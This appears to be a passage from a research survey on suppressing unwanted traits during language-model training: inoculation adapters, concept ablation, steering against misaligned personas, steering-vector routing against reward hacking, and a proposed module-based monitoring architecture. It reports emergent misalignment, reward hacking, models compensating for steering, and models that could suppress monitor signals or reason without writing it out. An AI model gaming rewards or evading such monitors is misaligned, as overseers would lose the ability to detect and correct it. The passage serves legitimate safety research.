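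In one test, a model was trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. Training on such advice can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The method reduced the misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model learned to answer in French about as well. Across nine tests, inoculation adapters had the best average trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, but the uncertainty was large. The basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones.

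Inoculation adapters can also work for a trait that no prompt brings out. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text written in a cipher it did not know. With an adapter for the cipher attached, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, although it never saw an ordinary French word during training.

Pushing a model away from a trait during training has given mixed results. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes directions associated with a trait from the model's activations while it trains. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that this reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code about tenfold in one 32-billion-parameter model. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a single experiment in which steering away from a misaligned persona raised misalignment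 from about 24% to 51%. The model may have learned to compensate for the steering and continued to do so after the steering stopped.

Most of these methods need examples or labels of the unwanted behaviour. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tried to replace the monitor with a direction in the model's activations, computed from about 20 pairs of honest and hacked solutions. Routing with this direction eliminated hacking in the first test, but so did routing with a direction based on vampires and werewolves. A separate teacher had supplied many of the hacks, so the directions could distinguish the teacher's text from the model's own without recognising hacking. None of the directions classified attempts well when the model produced them all itself.

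### Module use as a warning signal

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, propose using separate modules to monitor what a model is doing. Their router would send each token through labelled modules and experts, some for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity and others for kinds of reasoning such as deception and long-term planning. A monitor would detect unusual combinations, such as virology with deception, and could then switch modules off or trigger further checks. Watts and Sokol want this signal because developers currently monitor models by reading their written reasoning, and models can increasingly solve problems without writing it out. They describe five planned experiments but report no results.

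Developers could trust the signal only if the model could not use the capability without its module. Ablation and relearning tests would have to show that the shared layers do not hold the capability. The router would also have to select the module reliably when the model uses the capability, but rarely during harmless work. Routing patterns alone would not be enough, as the tests on Command A+ showed. The separation would also have to survive RL, which could move the capability outside the module. Watts and Sokol add that training should never penalise a model for setting off the monitor, because that could teach it to suppress the signal. Even then, a model might combine harmless skills, such as general chemistry and planning, into something dangerous without using a labelled module.
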